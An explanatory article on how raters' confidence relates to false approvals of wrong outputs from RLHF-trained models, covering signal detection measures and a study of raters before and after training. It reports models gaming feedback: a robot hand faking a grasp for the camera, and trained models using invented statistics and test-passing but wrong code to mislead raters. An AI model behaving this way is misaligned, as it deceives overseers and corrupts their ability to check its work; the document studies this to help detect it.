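# Rater confidence when approving incorrect outputs of feedback-trained models

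## What is a false approval, and what could a rater know about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a model, usually a language model, to produce outputs that people rate highly. Raters judge the model's outputs, and developers use the judgments to make highly rated kinds of output more common. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a scoring formula, such as explaining a legal clause or summarising a novel, because people generally find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

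A weakness of training on rater feedback is that raters sometimes approve a wrong output as correct. This is a false approval, and training treats it like any other approval. Whether it does lasting damage depends partly on how often it happens and partly on whether the rater had any sense at the time that her verdict might be wrong.

### From a verdict to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune a language model that can already predict text on good answers that people have written. They then show a rater two answers to the same prompt and record which one the rater prefers. They use a large set of these comparisons to train a reward model, which outputs a single number estimating how well raters would like a given answer. The reward model is often a language model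 whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs this number. Finally, the original language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The step from comparisons to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B):

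P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only through the raters' choices.

A trained model can favour an error more strongly than its raters did. Suppose a prompt has one right answer and one wrong but more fluent answer, and raters prefer the wrong one 70% of the time. The scores that best fit these preferences put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the optimisation stage, developers maximise the expected score minus a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the starting model. The solution multiplies the starting odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.85/τ). If the model initially gave the two answers equally often and τ is 0.5, the odds rise from even to about 5.4 to 1,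 so the trained model gives the wrong answer 84% of the time. A weaker penalty would raise that figure further. The literature review in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion from work on reward models and on machine learning more broadly, finding that flaws in a training signal can survive learning and grow stronger through optimisation.

Real reward models also generalise from one prompt to the next, which makes the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an output's correctness, the rating a person gives it, and the reward in training, which is a cheap automatic substitute for the person. The substitute inherits the person's weaknesses, and the paper cites evidence that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering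 or long. A language model can raise its reward either by being right more often or by sounding more assertive, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between these improvements.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in robotics. Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. Evaluators approved, and training reinforced the trick. The camera angle left out the information that would have exposed the error, and as far as one can tell, nobody had been careless. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

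### Four outcomes and two numbers

A rater can prefer one of two answers without judging either correct. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. To count false approvals, researchers need raters to judge an answer correct or wrong, and they need something to check that judgment against.

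The gold label is the best available verdict on the output, made without the rater's limits of time or information, though it can still be wrong. For questions about long passages, Wen and colleagues used the answer that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. For programming problems, they ran each program against a set of tests, 34 on average, and counted it correct only if it passed them all. Gold labels like these cost too much to collect for every training example, so developers rely on ordinary raters.

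Comparing the rater's verdict with the gold label gives four possible outcomes. The names in the table come from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for yes-or-no judgments. Here, the signal is a correct output.

| Gold label | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Hit | Miss |
| Wrong | False alarm (here, a false approval) | Correct rejection |

The false approval rate, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate, is the number of false approvals divided by the number of wrong outputs. The share of approvals that are wrong instead divides false approvals by all approvals, so it also depends on how often the model is right.

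Taken alone, a false approval rate is ambiguous. A rater may approve many wrong outputs because she cannot tell them from correct ones, or because she can tell them apart fairly well but approves anything that looks passable. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the standard way of separating these. Imagine that each output leaves the rater with an impression of correctness, a point on a line. Impressions of wrong outputs scatter in a bell curve around one value and impressions of correct outputs around a higher one, with the same spread. The distance between the two centres, in units of that spread, is d′ (read "d-prime"), her ability to tell correct from wrong. She approves whenever the impression passes a threshold, the criterion c. A value of zero puts the threshold halfway between the two centres, and a negative value means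 that she approves readily. With H for the hit rate and F for the false approval rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose a rater named Ines judges 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, and approves 93 of the correct ones and 31 of the wrong ones. Her d′ is 1.48 + 0.50, or about 2, and her c is about −0.5. The table compares her results with those of a colleague, Tom, and with her own after someone has told her to be stricter.

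| Rater | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Ines, after the warning | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Tom | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

The warning halves Ines's false approval rate without making her any better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and she now rejects 16 correct outputs, up from 7. Tom has the same false approval rate as Ines had at the start, but he wasn't lenient to begin with. To get down to 16%, he would have to move his threshold so far that he rejected half of the correct outputs. So if raters' false approval rate rises after a round of training, it matters whether the outputs have become harder to judge or the raters have become more willing to approve. The formulas can distinguish these two causes only to the extent that the assumption of equal bell curves holds.

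### Judging the output and judging the verdict

So far the rater has judged only whether the output is right, which psychologists call the type-1 judgment. She can also judge how likely her verdict is to be right, which is the type-2 judgment. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish the two by subject matter, with type 1 concerning the state of the world and type 2 concerning whether the person's own responses are correct. Someone can be good at one kind of judgment and poor at the other.

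Suppose another rater, Ruth, has exactly the same record as Ines, having approved 93 correct outputs and 31 wrong ones. No type-1 statistic would show any difference between them. Both now mark each approval "sure" or "unsure". Each is sure of 69 of her 93 good approvals, but Ines is sure of only 7 of her 31 false ones, while Ruth is sure of 23, about the same proportion as for her good ones.

The developer who trains on their labels would quickly notice a difference. Each rater approved 124 outputs, of which 31, or 25%, were wrong. If the developer discards Ines's unsure approvals, 76 remain, of which 7 are wrong, so the error rate falls to 9%. Discarding Ruth's leaves 92 approvals with 23 wrong, which is still 25%. Either way, the developer loses 24 good labels. The developer could instead have a colleague recheck the unsure approvals. Half of Ines's 48 would turn out to be mistakes, but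 Ruth's 32 would include only 8 of her 31 mistakes. Because Ruth's unsure approvals are wrong no more often than her confident ones, the developer needs another source of information to clean her labels.

A rater who believes an output is wrong will normally reject it, so even Ines would not normally recognise a false approval as she makes it. Maniscalco and Lau make this point about two-way choices in general. People should pick the response they think is more likely to be correct, so the type-2 judgment is about whether it is likely *enough* by their own standard. Ines can still notice that her grounds for approving are weak.

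Some false approvals will feel well supported to the rater. In the signal detection model, Ines's 7 confident mistakes are about the fewest that anyone with her d′ could make while being sure of 69 correct outputs. Those 7 wrong outputs gave her impressions as strong as many correct ones did, so she could not pick them out by introspection. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who performs at chance. Her correct answers are flukes, and nothing in her own mind could separate them from her errors. Measures of type-2 ability have to allow for this limit. A model that makes its errors harder to see may therefore reduce both the accuracy of raters' verdicts and what raters can know about their own mistakes.

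### What developers record

Raters' doubts mostly seem not to reach the training data, so most of this may matter little in practice. It is hard to see what the large laboratories do. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. By his account, the most common technique is a graded scale on which the rater marks which answer is better and by how much. In some work, including early work at the AI company Anthropic that used an eight-point scale, developers reduced this rating to a binary signal before training the reward model.

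*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the fullest recent public description of how preference annotations are collected. The dataset contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five annotators on each. Annotators chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. The options recorded how strongly annotators preferred a response, but not how confident they were. Annotators also wrote one or two sentences of justification, and could search the internet but not use language models. For each comparison, NVIDIA kept the three annotations that agreed most and averaged them. It dropped comparisons on which even those three diverged widely, and left those that averaged to a tie out of reward-model training.

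Strength of preference differs from confidence, though it can look like a substitute. A rater may be certain that one answer is slightly better. She may also think one answer is much better if its key citation is real, but have no idea whether it is. Strength is a type-1 judgment, about the outputs. Other datasets record it too, including MultiPref, which is used in the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) and marks each preference as clear or slight. Strength also reflects habit. In the NVIDIA data, annotators from one contractor mostly gave firm preferences, while those from another clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors' training may explain this, though easier prompts could also have contributed.

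The strength of a rater's preference partly indicates how settled it is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged 75 of the same pairs after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side 73.9% of the time when they had called one response "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the stronger preferences to test models. The sample is small, and repeating a verdict is weak evidence that it was right, since an answer that misled a rater once may well mislead her again three days later.

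Ordinary quality control has a similar gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, report that developers often treat human labels as a gold standard and that the usual safeguard is to have experts check a sample. They model a poor annotator as one who sometimes labels at random. Random labels do limited harm to the ranking of answers. If careful raters prefer the right answer 90% of the time and one label in five is a coin flip, the right answer still wins 82% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Labels do more harm when careful raters agree in preferring a wrong answer. Filtering for agreement keeps these labels, and if raters also score how strongly they prefer an answer, these labels may appear to be the clearest in the set. Wen and colleagues, unusually, asked their raters how confident they were that each output was correct.

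## How is a rater's knowledge of their own errors measured?

Researchers compare raters' stated confidence with whether their verdicts match gold labels. They can score this comparison in several ways, and a rater may look worse on one measure and unchanged on another. This is likely when wrong outputs become harder to spot, so the choice of measure matters for feedback-trained models.

### Confidence in right and mistaken verdicts

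A rater can mark each verdict as high or low confidence. Maniscalco and Lau summarise such marks with two proportions. The type-2 hit rate is the share of her correct verdicts that she marked high, and the type-2 false alarm rate is the share of her mistaken verdicts that she marked high. If she has any insight into her own errors, the hit rate will be higher. A type-2 false alarm can be a mistaken rejection as well as a mistaken approval.

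Both proportions rise if the rater says "high" more freely. Psychologists call this general tendency metacognitive bias and usually measure it by average confidence. A measure of metacognitive sensitivity should capture how well her confidence separates right verdicts from mistaken ones, whatever her bias. Fleming and Lau explain why the obvious candidates fail to do this. A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy shifts with bias. In the extreme case, if she marks every verdict low out of modesty, her confidence doesn't vary and so can't correlate with accuracy, however much she privately knows. Another idea is to copy the formula for d′ and subtract z(type-2 false alarm rate) from z(type-2 hit rate). That formula assumes that confidence in right and in mistaken verdicts follows two bell curves of equal width. But if a rater's impressions of the outputs follow bell curves, her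 approvals come only from the parts above her threshold, which are not themselves bell curves.

A common solution is the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. With a confidence scale from 1 to 4, the researcher first counts only the 4s as high confidence, then the 3s and 4s, then everything except the 1s. Each time, she calculates the share of right verdicts given with high confidence (the hit rate) and the share of mistaken verdicts given with high confidence (the false alarm rate). She plots each pair as a point, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical, and draws a curve through the points from the bottom left corner to the top right. In theory, a rater who starts reporting higher confidence overall moves along the same curve, so the area under it measures sensitivity without bias. This area equals the probability that a randomly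 chosen right verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen mistaken one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to being right, and 1 when every right verdict has a higher rating than every mistaken one.

### Calibration

The area depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would be the same if the rater called her four levels 60, 70, 80 and 90% or 96, 97, 98 and 99%. Calibration does depend on the numbers, because it measures whether verdicts she calls 80% certain are right 80% of the time. Fleming and Lau give a contrived example of someone who gets 60% of questions right, and says "90%" whenever she is right and "80%" whenever she is wrong. Her ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, so the area under her curve is 1. But her average confidence is 86%, far above her accuracy.

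The Brier score, a standard grade for probability judgments, combines both qualities. For each verdict, the researcher takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for mistaken), then averages over verdicts. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of verdicts that are right. It peaks when p is 50%, so hard tasks raise the score however much insight the rater has. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right at that level. Resolution reflects how much that share differs between confidence levels. The person in the example has an outcome variance of 0.24, a calibration error of 0.262 and a resolution of 0.24, for a score of 0.262. An equally accurate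 rater with no insight who said "60%" every time would get 0.24, a better score than hers.

A developer should still prefer a rater who says "90%" when she is right and "80%" when she is wrong to one who always says "60%". After checking a sample of the first rater's verdicts, the developer could treat "90%" as right and "80%" as wrong, but a constant "60%" can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The developer can correct for poor calibration as long as the relationship between stated confidence and accuracy stays the same, which it may not if the model's outputs change.

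### What fitting meta-d′ does

The area under the type-2 curve has a serious weakness because it depends on how hard the task is. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that easier tasks involve less guessing, and that even an ideal judge of her own performance cannot know which guesses will be correct. The area therefore rises with d′ even when the rater uses her evidence no better than before.

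Maniscalco and Lau made a method out of this dependence. Each combination of d′ and c implies a particular type-2 curve for a rater who makes full use of her impressions. A researcher can therefore work backwards, from the confidence ratings that a real rater gave to the d′ that would have produced them in an ideal one. They call the result meta-d′. The fit has five steps:

1. Count the verdicts by gold label, verdict and confidence level. A four-level scale gives 16 counts.
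2. Compute d′ and c from the verdicts alone, ignoring confidence.
3. Imagine an ideal rater who draws her verdict and her confidence from the same impression. She has one threshold for approving, three more above it that separate the four levels of confidence in an approval, and three below it for rejections. Make her as lenient as the real rater by fixing the ratio c/d′ at the real rater's value.
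4. For a trial value of the ideal rater's d′ and confidence thresholds, work out how often she would use each confidence level for hits, misses, false approvals and correct rejections. Each probability is the area under a bell curve between two neighbouring thresholds, divided by the whole area on that side of the approval threshold.
5. Adjust the trial values until they make the real rater's confidence ratings as probable as possible. The ideal rater's d′ at that point is meta-d′.

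The division in step 4 removes the effect of how often the rater was right, so meta-d′ reflects only how her confidence varied once she had given her verdict. The M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, measures her metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that her confidence used as much information as her verdicts did. To illustrate a loss of information, Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million verdicts with a d′ of 2. The simulated confidence was based on the same impression as the verdict, plus random noise with the same spread as the bell curves. The fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07, so the M-ratio was just over 0.5.

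Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind a decision was lost before the confidence rating. The ratio cannot identify the source of the loss, because noise in the evidence and a confidence threshold that varies between verdicts have the same effect on it. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, points out that the ratio can also exceed 1, for instance when people keep processing information after they decide. A rater may approve a summary, then notice a wrong date and report low confidence in her approval.

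Whether to divide meta-d′ by d′ depends on the purpose. Maniscalco and Lau describe two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2. Their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their mistakes equally well, which is what matters to a developer who wants to find bad labels. But the observer with the lower d′ does this with less evidence, and so has the higher M-ratio. A researcher needs the M-ratio to find out whether a model has damaged raters' insight beyond making their task harder.

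### Approvals alone

All these scores normally pool approvals with rejections, but only an approval can be a false approval. Maniscalco and Lau also define the two type-2 rates for a single kind of response. For approvals they are:

type-2 hit rate for approvals = highly confident correct approvals / all correct approvals

type-2 false alarm rate for approvals = highly confident false approvals / all false approvals

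Ines was sure of 69 of her 93 correct approvals (74%) and 7 of her 31 false ones (23%). Ruth was sure of 74% of each. Researchers can draw a type-2 curve for approvals in the same way, or fit meta-d′ to the approval counts alone. The M-ratio for approvals is 1 for Ines and 0 for Ruth.

Pooling approvals and rejections can hide a problem with approvals, because the overall type-2 false alarm rate is an average of the rates for the two responses, weighted by the number of mistakes of each kind. Maniscalco and Lau consider an observer with a d′ of 2 and no bias towards either response. If the confidence thresholds are one unit either side of the decision threshold, the observer is highly confident in 14% of mistakes of each kind. If the thresholds are moved so that the observer becomes highly confident more readily in one response and less readily in the other, the rates become 25% for the first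 response and 4% for the second, but the overall rate is still 14%. If the first response were approval, the observer would be highly confident in a quarter of false approvals, and the overall rate would not show this.

The same goes for meta-d′. In another simulation with a d′ of 2, Maniscalco and Lau made confidence noisier for one response than for the other. The overall meta-d′ was 1.17, while separate fits for each response gave 0.77 and 1.56. Such a gap can also arise without any difference in metacognition. If impressions of correct and wrong outputs have unequal variances, a fit that assumes equal variances can produce a gap just as large. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, still recommends assuming equal variances for most purposes, because the usual way of estimating them relies on the confidence ratings that the researcher is trying to explain.

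### More confident errors with unchanged insight

An example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a rater's impressions of correct outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, or N(1,1). Before feedback training, her impressions of wrong outputs follow N(−1,1). Training leaves the correct outputs unchanged but makes errors harder to see, so her impressions of wrong outputs then follow N(0,1). Both before and after training, she approves any output whose impression is above 0, and is highly confident in her approval if the impression is above 1. The last two rows of the table assume that half of all outputs are wrong.

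| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2 | 1 |
| Correct outputs approved | 84% | 84% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 16% | 50% |
| Highly confident share of correct approvals | 59% | 59% |
| Highly confident share of false approvals | 14% | 32% |
| Area under the type-2 curve, approvals alone | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Highly confident approvals that are right | 96% | 76% |
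| Other approvals that are right | 72% | 50% |

Out of every 100 wrong outputs, the rater confidently approved 2 before training and 16 after it. This is partly because the rater falsely approved more outputs overall, but the share of false approvals that were confident also more than doubled. Before training, only the far tail of the curve for wrong outputs lay above the approval threshold at 0, and the tail thins so quickly that very little of it lay above 1. After training, the curve peaks at 0, and nearly a third of its upper half lies above 1.

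A rater can make more confident errors, and the area can fall, without her self-knowledge getting worse. This rater bases her confidence on her impressions exactly as she did before, and her M-ratio is 1 throughout. The rise from 14% to 32% and the fall in the area from 0.80 to 0.69 occur because the wrong outputs have become more convincing, so the evidence misleads her more often and more strongly.

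They do mean that her confidence is less useful to anyone who relies on it. If she had learned from experience to call her highly confident approvals "96% certain", she would now be overconfident by 20 percentage points. To stay calibrated, she would have to know that the model's errors had changed, and she may be unable to tell this from the outputs she sees. The M-ratio does not capture this problem because the fit can place the confidence thresholds anywhere, regardless of what the confidence levels are supposed to mean. Reporting only the M-ratio could therefore hide a serious loss of calibration, while reporting only confident errors could make a harder task look like a loss of insight.

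The example also suggests a check that needs only a few percentages. Let H be the share of correct outputs that raters approve, F the share of wrong outputs that they approve, and H₂ the highly confident share of their correct approvals. If raters make full use of their impressions, and the equal bell curves hold, then

expected confident share of false approvals = Φ(z(H × H₂) − d′) / F

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z. The product H × H₂ is the share of all correct outputs that raters approve with high confidence. Taking z locates their confidence threshold, and subtracting d′ shows where the same threshold falls on the curve for wrong outputs. With the figures after training, the formula gives 32%. If the observed share were 45%, the rise in difficulty would not account for all of it. A fit to the approvals would then give an M-ratio of about 0.56.

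### How the measures perform on real data

Psychologists used most of these measures for years without testing them much against data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 of them on six existing datasets, in which people chose between two answers about what they saw and rated their confidence. The 17 included the area under the type-2 curve, two correlation coefficients, meta-d′, and versions of the older measures corrected for performance by division or subtraction. Two came from explicit models of how noise gets into confidence.

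To test validity, Rahnev altered a few real confidence ratings, lowering them by one point after some right answers and raising them by one point after some wrong ones. This should lower any valid measure of insight, and it lowered all 17. In one dataset, the average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the ratings, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. He measured precision by comparing each measure's drop with its ordinary fluctuation between batches of trials. Sixteen measures were about equally precise, and a model-based measure called meta-uncertainty was a little over half as precise as the rest. Precision was much higher in larger batches. Altering 2% of the ratings lowered the scores by about a third of a standard deviation in batches of 50 trials, and by a full standard deviation in batches of 400.

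The measures differed much more in how they responded to task difficulty. When the task got easier, the five uncorrected measures, including meta-d′ and the area, rose by between 1.3 and 3 standard deviations. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, fell by 0.18, a slight overcorrection. The difference between meta-d′ and d′ fell by 0.58, and Rahnev advises against using difference measures to correct for performance. No measure was clearly better than the M-ratio overall, and he keeps it as the default.

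The M-ratio still has faults that could mislead a study of raters. It tends to rise when people give higher confidence ratings in general, and it rises when a test mixes easy and hard items. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, explain that people can use an item's evident difficulty to judge how confident they should be. Language model outputs also vary in how hard they are to judge, from obvious nonsense to a good paragraph with one wrong figure. If training removed the nonsense and left the subtle errors, raters' M-ratio could fall only because the items had become more uniform in difficulty.

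The M-ratio can also be unreliable when tasks are very hard. Guggenmos found in simulations that when confidence is moderately noisy, the M-ratio drops towards zero as accuracy approaches chance, even though the amount of noise stays the same. Data from a large public collection of confidence studies showed a gentle decline in the M-ratio at higher levels of d′, as in the simulations, but too few people performed near chance to test the drop towards zero. If a model's errors become so convincing that raters do little better than guess, a low M-ratio would therefore be poor evidence that their insight had failed.

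### How many judgments are enough?

Rahnev estimated each measure separately from people's odd and even trials and correlated the results. With 100 trials the correlation exceeded 0.83 for all 17 measures, but with 50 it averaged only 0.42. Guggenmos did a similar analysis of the M-ratio and got much lower values, at best 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials and about 0.7 with 400 to 600. Rahnev attributes the difference to the data, because Guggenmos drew on many studies with mixed conditions, while Rahnev chose large datasets and analysed one condition at a time. A study of raters judging varied outputs would be more like Guggenmos's data.

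Accuracy affects the reliability of M-ratios as much as the number of trials does. In Guggenmos's simulations of two separate sessions, simulated participants who were right 80% of the time had M-ratios that correlated at about 0.8 between sessions with 400 to 600 trials. At 60% accuracy, it took around 1,000 trials to reach a correlation of 0.6. Recording the choice and the confidence in a single response also seems to improve reliability. Across the real studies, average reliability was 0.83 with this format and 0.51 when people gave their confidence after choosing, though the two formats were used in different studies with different tasks.

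M-ratio scores from different days agree far less than scores from the same session. Rahnev had one suitable dataset, in which 70 people did the same task on six days. The M-ratio's day-to-day reliability was 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.23 with 100. The reliability of average confidence was above 0.86 even with the fewest trials. People evidently have a stable tendency to report high or low confidence, but their M-ratio on one day poorly predicts their M-ratio on another. A developer therefore could not safely use one session to identify the raters who know their own errors. Comparing the same raters' average M-ratio before and after training is easier, because low reliability partly reflects small differences between people, and these do not weaken a comparison of each person with herself.

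Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparisons within the same people, ideally 400 or more for comparisons between individuals, a single level of difficulty where possible, and a d′ above 1, which is roughly 69% accuracy. These numbers of trials are hard to reach in a study of raters. Judging a display of letters takes a second or two, but if checking a long answer takes five minutes, 400 judgments take 33 hours. Measures specific to approvals need even more trials because they use only part of the data. A rater who judges 100 outputs, half of them wrong, and approves 16% of the wrong ones will produce 8 false approvals. If 14% of those are highly confident, the researcher has about one to analyse. With 400 outputs, there would be 32 false approvals, four or five of them highly confident, and the standard error on the highly confident share would still be about 6 percentage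 points.

Choosing the outputs carefully matters as much as collecting enough judgments. For M-ratios to be comparable, raters should see a similar mix of difficulty before and after training, which is hard to arrange when training changes the difficulty of the errors. Raters should also see many different outputs. The standard fit treats every verdict as independent, but if twenty raters are misled by the same paragraph, their verdicts are mostly evidence about that paragraph. All the evidence in Rahnev's comparison of these measures comes from visual tasks. He expects the results to carry over to other kinds of judgment, but that still needs testing.

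Hierarchical estimation makes better use of short sessions. The standard method fits each person separately and averages the results, so a noisy estimate from a few dozen verdicts counts as much as a reliable one from several hundred. Fleming's method fits everyone at once. It assumes that individual M-ratios vary around a group value, estimates that value along with the individual ones, and pulls the less certain estimates towards the group value. It also carries the uncertainty about each person into the comparison between groups. The method handles empty cells too, such as when a rater has no highly confident false approvals. Standard fits often need a small artificial count added to these cells, which can distort the estimate when there are few trials. In Fleming's simulations, the hierarchical fit did better than the alternatives when data were scarce.

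The hierarchical M-ratio is probably the best available tool for testing whether raters as a group lost insight after a round of training. It is less useful for judging individual raters. Guggenmos warns that individual scores from separately fitted groups are not comparable, because each fit pulls people towards their own group's average. In his data, the hierarchical M-ratio also fell more steeply than the ordinary one as d′ rose. If training lowers raters' accuracy, their hierarchical M-ratio might therefore rise a little for reasons unrelated to insight.

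## What happened to raters' confidence after RLHF?

The only direct comparison of raters' confidence before and after RLHF is a study by Wen and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024 and was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. After RLHF, raters approved many more wrong outputs, and in question answering they approved more wrong answers with complete certainty. It is less clear whether they had become surer of each mistake or were only making more mistakes. Their stated confidence is also hard to interpret because of how the researchers paid them.

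### The raters and their task

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. From each question's four choices, the researchers kept the correct one and the most popular wrong one. A model picked one of the two and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the question, both choices, the argument and the passage, and had three minutes to decide which choice was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so raters had to rely on the argument and check what they could.

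The programming problems came from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic exercises. A model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

The 35 question-answering raters were freelancers from Upwork who spoke English natively, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The 10 programming raters were students, mainly of computer science or electronic engineering, who knew Python well. The researchers chose them from 45 question-answering candidates and 20 programming candidates, who each judged ten trial outputs. They dropped question-answering raters who were wrong too often, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and programmers who cheated or tested carelessly. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than unscreened ones.

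There were three training runs, two for question answering and one for programming. Both question-answering runs started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a small open model. The run the researchers call task-specific used a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. The one they call general used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming run rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot had relied on two or three simple tests per program. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute whether these runs resemble ordinary RLHF, but they did not repeat the human study.

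For each run, raters judged outputs from the trained model and from the same model before training, without knowing which was which. No rater saw the same question twice. Raters chose one of five responses, which in question answering ranged from "The answer is A (100% confidence)" through "I'm not sure (50% confidence)" to 100% confidence in B. The researchers converted each response into a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that the model's output was correct. They counted 75% and 100% as approval.

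"Not sure" counts as a refusal to approve. A rater who gives that response to a wrong answer hasn't found the error, but she doesn't add to the false approval rate. If a more persuasive argument moves her one step up the scale, to 75%, her response counts as a false approval.

### More wrong outputs approved

| Training run | False approval rate before | After | Error rate over all outputs before | After |
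|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that both models got wrong. In question answering, each question had just one wrong choice, so both models argued for the same answer and raters could only have been responding to differences in the arguments. Each run has its own set of shared mistakes, which probably explains why the two runs have different starting rates (41.0% and 46.7%) although they began with the same model.

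Raters also approved more outputs overall, though the models' correctness barely improved. The approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points in the task-specific run, 9.4 in the general run and 14.3 in programming.

Of the 250 questions in each comparison, the researchers drew 100 that both models got right and 100 that both got wrong, so each false approval rate rests on only about 100 outputs. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error of a before-and-after difference would be about 7 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points, but it could easily explain a shift of a few points between neighbouring confidence levels.

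The error rate rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific run, 76% in the general run and 90% (nine of ten people) in programming, so the result does not seem to come from a few gullible raters. A paired test gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The raters also kept trying. In question answering they used the full three minutes for both models, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

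After the task-specific run, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. An M-ratio would be unreliable at that level of accuracy.

### Confidence in wrong outputs

Wen and colleagues plotted how confident raters were, on a five-level scale, when they judged wrong outputs, and call the results preliminary. In question answering, raters labelled more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that the programmers hesitated to call any program bug-free because they knew how hard the problems were. They report no statistical test of either change.

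Raters' written reasons give some idea of where their certainty came from. The trained model used invented statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals. The rater agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In programming, another rater wrote four tests for a wrong program from the trained model. The program passed all four, and the rater was completely sure it was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The starting model's program for the same problem had failed the first test. Neither rater was careless, and the programmer had better grounds for confidence than most people who approve code.

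An extra experiment helps rule out the possibility that any further training makes raters more confident. The researchers trained models with rewards only for correct answers and programs that passed every APPS test. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. The models became correct more often, and the false approval rate rose much less than in the main runs.

After RLHF, raters became more confident in the programming task and, according to the researchers, better calibrated. In question answering, they more often said that they were not sure. The reward there depended only on the choice of answer, so training didn't reward better arguments, and raters generally found the model's arguments unconvincing. The low false approval rate in question answering is therefore partly due to raters who couldn't tell whether an answer was right, rather than raters who spotted the error.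 The same doubts would also have led them to approve fewer correct answers. Still, raters' confidence responded to the quality of what they read, which is a reason not to dismiss the ratings as noise.

### More false approvals, or more confidence in each?

The chart covers all wrong outputs, including the ones that raters rejected. Let F be the false approval rate and s the share of false approvals that raters give with certainty. The chart's figure for confident false approvals is the product of the two:

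wrong outputs approved with certainty = F × s

When raters approve a larger share of wrong outputs (F), the share they approve with certainty also rises, even if the fraction of false approvals made with certainty (s) stays the same. For example, if raters were always certain in half of their false approvals, confident false approvals would have grown from 20.5% to 32.6% of wrong outputs in the task-specific run. For any constant s, they would have grown by a factor of 1.59 in that run, 1.50 in the general run and 1.62 in programming. Only an increase beyond those factors would mean that raters had become more likely to be certain when they approved a wrong output.

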